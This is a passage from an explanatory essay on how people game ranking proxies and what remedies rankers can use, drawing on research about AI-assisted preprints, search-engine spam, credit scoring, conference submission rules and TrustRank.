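Kusumegi and colleagues then looked at complex prose, meaning long sentences and long words. They measured quality by whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI use, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. They found the same reversal for promotional language.

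The result held when the researchers accounted for the month of posting, which matters because a preprint from spring 2024 had little time to reach a journal. It also held in a separate set of 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviewers' scores.

An editor who used to treat complex prose as a good sign would now be wrong about AI-assisted papers, because the complex ones do worse than the simpler ones. This reversal is a severe change in the likelihood. The evidence of a change in the prior is weaker. Kusumegi and colleagues describe an influx of polished but underwhelming papers, but the reversal is a difference among AI-assisted papers, so it doesn't show that they are worse on average than other papers. Reviewers may also recognize machine-written prose and mark it down, in which case some of the reversal reflects their taste rather than the quality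 of the research.

AI also affected which earlier work researchers found. Kusumegi and colleagues used records of 246 million views and downloads of arXiv papers to compare readers who arrived from Bing with those who arrived from Google, before and after Bing added an AI chatbot in February 2023. After the change, Bing's users opened books 26.3% more often, and the typical document they opened was about two months newer. Adopters were also 11.9% more likely to cite books, although on SSRN the difference could have been due to chance. This fits the earlier finding that adopters cited slightly newer and less-cited work.

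None of these comparisons proves that AI was the cause, as Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge. Their method examines only abstracts, can't tell which co-author used AI, and misses people who edit its output heavily. A productive spell can also be mistaken for the start of AI use, because an author who writes more papers has more chances to trigger the detector, and this weakens the estimate of extra output. The data also predate models that can do much of the research as well as the writing.

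## What rankers can do and what each remedy costs

In a follow-up article, also from 2010, Marinos asked what a ranker can do once a proxy starts to fail. He called it a structured brainstorm and sorted most of the remedies into two groups, better measures and human discretion. Rankers have since tried nearly all of them, and economists have worked out the drawbacks of some.

### Keeping the rule secret

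The simplest remedy is to keep the ranking formula secret. Marinos objected in the first article that site owners can learn how it works by changing something on a page and seeing whether the page's ranking changes. They may not even need to do that, since the students in the ranking competitions described earlier didn't know the formula and copied whichever document had won.

In *Competitive Retrieval*, Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) ran similar competitions in which each document competed on several queries about one topic. Students again copied past winners, though less so when they could use generative AI. Some competitions used a conventional ranker that combines a set of chosen features, and others used a neural ranker built on a language model. The neural ranker's order varied more from one query to the next, which made it much harder for a document to rank first for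 several queries at once. But all the queries in a group expressed the same need, so searchers who worded it slightly differently would have got different lists.

Publishing the ranking rule wouldn't necessarily stop authors from repeatedly rewriting their documents to rank higher. Nachimovsky and colleagues proved that when authors know the rule and compete on several queries, there may be no set of documents that every author would leave unchanged. With two authors and three queries, such a set exists only if the ideal share of a document to devote to a query is at most half. Even at exactly half, authors who take turns rewriting can keep overtaking each other forever.

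*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports a field experiment in Kenya that measured how much a formula's performance depends on keeping it secret. Volunteers installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, much as digital lenders do to set credit limits. In some weeks they could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high earners, based on their calls, texts and app use. A randomly chosen group also saw the exact formula, with sliders for calculating what they would earn. Disclosure reduced the performance of standard formulas by 23%, with a margin of error of about 12 points.

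So secrecy helped a good deal, at least over the week that each offer lasted. The researchers never gave anyone a secret formula after showing them the open one for the same trait. Participants had little chance to probe the formula, unlike site owners, who have years to do it.

Björkegren and colleagues also point out that secrecy conflicts with people's demand to know how an algorithm judged them, and that a hidden rule can fail unexpectedly once someone works it out. In Frankel and Kartik's terms, secrecy makes the score harder to fake on average, but it may widen the gap between specialists with the resources to probe the algorithm and owners without them. In their model, differences in gaming ability are what make the score less informative.

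### Using more proxies

Combining any number of proxies in a formula produces a single, more complicated proxy. Marinos thought adding parameters would help in the short term but doubted it was a permanent solution.

We can test this with the earlier model, in which a single score explains 68% of the variation in quality at the fixed point when *m* = 1. Suppose the ranker adds a second score and weights the two equally, and each would measure quality exactly if nobody gamed it. If one trick raises both scores, the figure stays at 68%. If each score takes separate work to raise, an owner gains only half as much from a point on either one, and so raises each half as far. The average of the two is then equivalent to one score that is half as easy to fake, and it explains 85%. If, in addition, the owners who are good at faking one score are no better than anyone else at faking the other, the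 distortions partly cancel and the average explains 91%.

Several proxies combined still amount to one proxy, but a more complicated one that can be much harder to fake. The difficulty is finding scores that the same trick can't raise together. An expired domain name brings its old links and perhaps its old visitors too, so counting both adds little protection against someone who buys one.

Rankers may do better to estimate relevance from how a document has changed over time. Vasilisky, Kurland and colleagues tested this in *Content-Based Relevance Estimation in Retrieval Settings with Ranking-Incentivized Document Manipulations* (2023), and their best methods substantially outperformed leading rankers that made no allowance for manipulation.

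Marinos considered using records of what users do after they click. He expected this to drive out most amateur manipulators, with some loss of privacy for users. But he thought the rewards would then go to the serious operators who remained, with their botnets and hacked sites.

One of his readers suggested multiplying scores instead of adding them. Suppose an honest page scores 5 on each of three measures, and a spam page scores 14, 1 and 1. The spam page wins by 16 to 15 if the ranker adds the scores, but loses by 14 to 125 if it multiplies them, because a given total yields the largest product when the scores are equal. But a spammer can spread the same 16 points evenly, at about 5.33 each, and win by 152 to 125.

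Ranking by a product gives the same order as ranking by the sum of the logarithms, so multiplying measures is like adding them with each further point on a measure counting for less. It helps if at least one measure is hard to raise, though high scores on the others can still make up for a low one. For example, scores of 12, 12 and 1 have a higher product (144) than scores of 5, 5 and 5 (125). Kleinberg and Raghavan's result about grading also implies that if no weighted sum of the marks would get a student to study, no product of them will either.

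Multiplying also penalizes good items that have one weak score. A new page might score 9, 9 and 0, with the 0 because nobody has linked to it yet. It would beat both of the others if the ranker added the scores, but come last if the ranker multiplied them.

More complicated formulas can also make the order less steady. *Ranking Robustness Under Adversarial Document Manipulations* (Goren, Kurland and colleagues, 2018) compared a simple weighted sum with a more flexible ranker built from decision trees, using documents from student competitions. The flexible ranker's order changed more when authors edited their documents. Penalizing large weights during training made both rankers steadier, but a steady order isn't necessarily a good one, since a ranker that ignored the documents would also be steady.

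### Giving the score less weight

A ranker can also keep the score as it is and respond to it less. In the earlier model, a page's score is *x* = *η* + *mβγ*. Measure quality, *η*, and gaming ability, *γ*, from their averages, since the ranker can subtract any constant. If the ranker estimates quality as *β* times the score, the error is

*βx* − *η* = −(1 − *β*)*η* + *mβ*²*γ*

Quality and gaming ability are independent and each has a variance of 1, so the average squared error is

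loss = (1 − *β*)² + *m*²*β*⁴

The first term is the loss from ignoring real differences in quality, and the second is the loss from rewarding gaming. With *m* = 1, a weight of 1 gives a total loss of 1, the same as ignoring the score. The fixed-point weight of 0.68 gives 0.318. Frankel and Kartik found that the best weight is 0.59, which gives 0.289.

Setting the weight slightly below the fixed point gives better results, even though it fits the data worse. The fixed-point weight already fits the data as well as possible, so a small reduction barely worsens the fit but immediately reduces gaming. The fixed point solves *β* + *m*²*β*³ = 1, and the best weight solves *β* + 2*m*²*β*³ = 1. The factor of 2 appears because a ranker who commits to a weight also accounts for the gaming that weight causes.

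The commitment is hard to keep because the ranker has to keep turning down a change that looks like an improvement. When the weight is 0.59, any analyst with the latest data could show that raising it to 0.74 would cut the loss to 0.258 if people gamed no more than before. But people would respond by gaming more, and the loss would rise to 0.37.

One small bank among many has no reason not to move from 0.59 to 0.74. Borrowers game a credit score in response to what banks do in general, so the bank gets the loss of 0.258 and hardly affects anyone's behaviour. Every other bank has the same reason to move, and together they end up back at the fixed point, with a loss of 0.318. In *Improving Information*, Frankel and Kartik suggest government policy or collusion as possible solutions. They list Google's search results, Amazon's product rankings and government targeting as cases where one ranker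 may be able to commit.

Even with commitment, the loss in this example falls by only 9%. Restraint helps more when the worse candidates are better at gaming. If quality and gaming ability have a correlation of −0.5, the loss falls by 19%, from 0.53 at the fixed point to 0.43 at the best weight.

Rankers can also trust a score too little. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* reports an experiment in which managers could base decisions on market prices that others might have manipulated. Managers made too little use of the prices when there were manipulators. Suspecting manipulation led them to make worse decisions even when nobody had manipulated the prices.

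A ranker who uses several measures can reduce some weights more than others. In Kenya, Björkegren and colleagues first spent weeks paying participants random amounts for single behaviours, such as 3 shillings for each evening text, to see how much each behaviour would change. According to their 2026 online appendix, making extra calls cost people about 14 times as much as sending the same number of extra texts. The researchers then trained "strategy-robust" formulas that accounted for how people would respond.

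Standard methods can drop the wrong predictor. The researchers simulated two behaviours, one more predictive at first but easier to fake. LASSO, a common technique that drops weak predictors, dropped the other behaviour, which was the one worth keeping.

When people had money at stake, the robust formulas were more accurate on average than LASSO's, and disclosing them reduced their performance by only 9.3%. They should also lose very little accuracy when kept secret. For guesses about income, the researchers' model predicts a typical error of $3.58 for the robust formula and $3.57 for LASSO's under secrecy, compared with $3.59 and $3.88 under disclosure. A formula based on a survey of how people would respond, rather than on how they responded when paid, had about four fifths of the predicted gain.

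But the stakes were only a few dollars a week, and someone who wants a large loan may go to far more trouble. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that a robust formula could do much worse than a standard one if its assumptions about how people will respond are wrong.

### Cleaning up the metric

*Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* (Gans and Kominers, 2026) shows that making a score somewhat harder to fake can increase gaming when scores set prices, such as wages or credit terms, but never when they assign a fixed number of places by rank. The result for prices differs from Frankel and Kartik's model, in which making a score harder to fake always reduces gaming.

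Suppose, for example, that a credit score adds a borrower's quality to *s* times a feature that borrowers can game. Before any gaming, the feature varies between borrowers as much as quality does, for unrelated reasons. The best estimate of quality then rises by 1/(1 + *s*²) for each point of the score, so a lender should give each point that much weight. A unit of gaming adds *s* points, which raises the estimate by *s*/(1 + *s*²). If lenders instead offered a fixed number of loans to the highest scorers, a borrower would gain by passing others, and how far each point moves them depends on the spread of the scores. The benefit of a unit of gaming would then be *s*/√(1 + *s*²).

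| Weight of the gameable part, *s* | Trust in each point | Reward for gaming when scores set prices | Reward for gaming when scores assign places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

(The last two columns are in different units, so only the changes within each column matter.)

When *s* is 3, the score is mostly noise and lenders hardly use it, so gaming it achieves little. Reducing *s* to 1 makes each point worth five times as much, which outweighs gaming's smaller effect on the score. The lender would have to get *s* below a third to make gaming less worthwhile than it was at the start. The score still becomes more informative as *s* falls, so the harm in this example is wasted effort, not worse lending.

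Search engines assign places, so on this account they can safely clean up their metrics. But the same logic limits what they gain by giving a score less weight. If a search engine ranks by one score alone, halving that score's weight leaves every page in the same place, with the same reward. To reduce the incentive to game the score, the engine has to use other evidence as well or make the top place worth less.

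### Shuffling the order

A search engine can make the top position less valuable by adding some chance to the ranking. In the earlier example, page A at the top got 700 clicks a month and page B below it got 300. If the search engine put A first only 60% of the time, A would get 540 clicks and B 460, so A's advantage would fall from 400 clicks to 80. But if A is the better page, another 160 clicks a month would go to the worse one.

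Shuffling goes against the probability ranking principle, which underlies most search engines. Under this principle, documents should appear in order of how likely they are to be relevant, with the most likely first. For a fixed set of documents, this is the best order, provided that searchers all want the same thing and one document doesn't make another redundant. Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, proved that this order can stop being the best once authors respond to the ranking.

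For example, suppose 60% of searches are about knees and 40% about elbows, and two doctors each write one page. The first writes equally well about both, with a quality of 1. The second has a quality of 0.9 on knees but only 0.1 on elbows. If the better page always comes first, the first doctor writes about knees and gets all of those searches. The second doctor would lose on knees, so they write about elbows. The average quality searchers get is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64. If the doctors swapped subjects, the average would be 0.94, but the first doctor could then go back to knees and get 60% of searches instead of 40%.

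Now suppose that when both pages are about the same subject, the search engine puts the better one first only 60% of the time. The first doctor would get 36% of all searches by going back to knees, less than the 40% from elbows, so the better arrangement is stable. The worse one is also stable, so randomizing doesn't guarantee that the doctors end up in the better one. Ben Basat and colleagues judged each rule by its worst stable outcome and found cases where randomizing did better even by that standard. They also found that the old principle remains optimal if every document covers one topic and every author writes equally well about all topics.

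Theorists disagree about whether the principle also makes rankings unstable. *The Search for Stability* (2023) describes a model in which the principle is best in the short term but can leave publishers with no stable outcome, while some other ranking rules lead to one. In *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games*, Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz proved for a different model that authors who keep improving their position always reach a stable outcome under the principle. Neither result establishes how real search results would behave.

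The games company Valve plans to add "a measured degree of randomness" to its recommendations by June 2027 and has cancelled the February 2027 edition of Steam Next Fest, its online festival of free demos (Beebom, 2026, *Valve Cancels Steam Next Fest's February 2027 Edition Amid Game Review Delays*). The October 2026 edition had 7,240 demos, 65% more than in June (UA.News, *Valve cancels February Steam Next Fest*). The randomness should help good games that nobody has noticed yet, but it also gives every bad game a few more players. If chance alone can bring an audience, submitting many poor games becomes slightly more attractive.

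### Making entry cost something

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. Its committee then began to worry about papers that addressed important problems but whose authors had relied on AI and couldn't explain the results. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes experimental rules for 2027. Nobody may be an author on more than five submissions. Submissions are public, carry their authors' names, and must include a video of an author explaining the work.

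The limit of five controls volume but doesn't distinguish good papers from bad. It may hurt a productive and careful group more than a careless author with two papers. The video is closer to what Spence's model requires, because explaining a proof for 25 minutes takes little preparation for someone who understands it, while anyone else has to learn it first. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require the author to be visible and prohibit AI from giving the talk. Reviewers can reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever its technical merits.

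In November, STOC listed 1,665 submissions, more than double the usual number. The committee had thought 1,200 to 1,600 was a reasonable forecast, and that there might be many more without new rules. One author appears on five submissions in a row, the maximum. Papers without a video by 16 November counted as withdrawn, so fewer than 1,665 may have been reviewed.

We can't tell how many submissions STOC would have received without the rules. Submissions to two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, rose by 50% and 66%, while those to the machine-learning conference ICLR tripled to 60,000. Judging by those increases, STOC's rules don't seem to have held numbers down much. But the committee also wanted speakers who understand their papers, and the list doesn't show whether the rules achieved this.

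The rules burden honest authors and the committee. The videos total roughly 700 hours, about seven for each of the committee's 99 members, though nobody has to watch them. A good mathematician may be a poor speaker, and a weak mathematician can rehearse an AI-written script. Naming the authors puts their reputations at stake, but it also lets reviewers favour people they have heard of, which brings back the popularity loop.

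Universities have a similar problem when they hire by counting papers. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, quotes the saying "Deans can't read but they can count" and admits that computer scientists often count papers too. He recommends guidelines from a group of theory faculty, under which a hiring committee considers at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and tests more thoroughly how well the candidate understands them.

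Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, reports that many European committees already ask for three papers, and that German and Dutch research funders also look at only a few. Huiberts concludes that papers beyond the third don't count. A limit of three removes most of the reward for quantity, but writing more can still help because candidates choose which three to send. If a candidate's papers vary in quality along a bell curve, the best three of 6 are on average 0.7 standard deviations above the candidate's usual standard, and the best three of 30 are 1.7 above it. Writing 30 papers only helps if they are nearly as good as the 6 would have been.

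The limit also works only if somebody reads the three papers. When Fortnow was a department chair, he asked each candidate to upload just one paper, and he isn't sure it always got read.

### Checking quality directly

A reader of Marinos's follow-up named the driving test as a proxy that works well, because you have to drive to pass it. The closer a test is to the real task, the harder it is to do well on the test without being good at the task. But testing this way takes more labor, since an examiner has to ride with every candidate.

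Rankers can save labour by measuring quality from a sample. If careful judges read 400 randomly chosen pages that pass, they can estimate the share of all passing pages that are good to within about five percentage points, whether there are ten thousand such pages or ten billion. A search engine could use such samples to detect that its pool had got worse.

Sampling is a much weaker deterrent. In the earlier example, a page that passed earned $100 a year. If the search engine checks one passing page in ten and removes the bad ones before they earn anything, a bad page that passes still earns $90 on average. The penalty for getting caught would have to exceed $900 to make such pages unprofitable. Losing a page is a far smaller penalty than that for an owner who can put up another for a few cents, so the penalty has to fall on something harder to replace, such as an old domain or a person's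 name.

arXiv uses names in this way. In May 2026, as Maruccia (2026) reported for the website TechSpot, it announced a one-year ban for authors who submit papers with clear evidence that they didn't check what AI wrote. After the ban, they must first publish in a reputable peer-reviewed venue before they can return. A year without arXiv is a serious penalty for a researcher. But the evidence consists of things like a chatbot's leftover offer to make changes, which anyone can delete. The rule punishes carelessness, and a careful author of worthless papers has little to fear from it.

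Checking every item directly takes time, and a large number of submissions can overwhelm reviewers. Valve's reviews normally took three to five business days, but UA.News reports that some stretched to several weeks in late 2026. Delays affect good developers as much as bad ones. Valve is hiring more reviewers and building tools that let developers fix problems before they submit.

AI could do some of this reading. Fortnow thinks it would read candidates' papers and letters more thoroughly than committees do, and that an AI interview could check whether candidates understand their own work. He suspects departments would be uneasy about it. Candidates would also prepare for whatever the AI rewards, just as site owners now write for answer engines.

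In a sense, users check quality without being paid when they stay on a page or leave it. But they can only react to what the ranker shows them, so a ranker who treats clicks as votes partly reproduces the old ranking. People can also fake users, and Deezer's estimate of fraudulent streams suggests that this is already routine where plays earn money.

### Trusting people and sites that others vouch for

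A ranker can extend human judgement to more pages by spreading it along links. Farach-Colton and colleagues' proof that link-based rankings can't resist spam doesn't apply to rankings that start from pages known to be honest. TrustRank, which Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Jan Pedersen proposed in 2004, is one such ranking. People choose a small set of good sites, and PageRank's bored surfer jumps only to these instead of to a random page.

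Throwaway pages then have no score of their own to pass on. Suppose a link farm's target receives a score of *L* through links from outside, and exchanges links with *k* throwaway pages as before. Each throwaway page gets *dT*/*k* from the target and passes on *d* times that, so altogether they return *d*²*T*:

*T* = *L* + *d*²*T*, which gives *T* = *L*/(1 − *d*²)

With *d* = 0.85, the farm multiplies the score it receives from outside by 3.6. The number of throwaway pages no longer affects the result, and a farm with no outside links scores zero. Under standard PageRank, a farm with 1,000 pages and no outside links scored 460 times the average.

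But a link from a trusted site is now even more valuable to spammers. People who buy expired domains or rent part of a respected site, which Google's 2024 rules tried to prevent, are buying that trust. Good sites can also lose out. If nobody who chose the trusted sites reads Swahili, an excellent site in Swahili may score no better than a link farm.

Marinos preferred to have no central list. He argued in the follow-up that if many people judge locally, each in their own way, there is no single proxy worth gaming. He compared this to immune systems, which differ so much between individuals that one virus rarely kills everybody. He thought Twitter already worked roughly like this for news, because a person decides at each step whether to pass something on, and people who spread false information or spam usually end up isolated. Search would be harder to distribute, but he saw a start in question-and-answer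 sites and in Wikipedia's network of trusted editors. He admitted that this might be optimistic.

Dividing a ranking's rewards among communities that judge differently can make faking unprofitable. Suppose first place is worth $10,000 and learning to fake a proxy costs $2,000. If one ranker controls the whole prize, faking earns $8,000. If ten communities each control a tenth of it and use different proxies, faking any one of them loses $1,000. This only works if the proxies differ, because one method would fool all ten communities if they all looked at the same follower counts.

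Twitter didn't develop as Marinos had hoped. In *The Spread of True and False News Online* (2018), Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral studied about 126,000 fact-checked stories shared there between 2006 and 2017. False stories spread further and faster than true ones, and people were 70% more likely to retweet them. Marinos was partly right about the users who spread false stories, who had fewer followers on average. But a false story could spread without well-connected people starting it, because enough others found it worth passing on.

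In 2016, Twitter also stopped leaving the choice to its users and began to reorder their feeds by what they were likely to engage with. This put a single ranker with a single proxy back between the person who shares a post and their followers.
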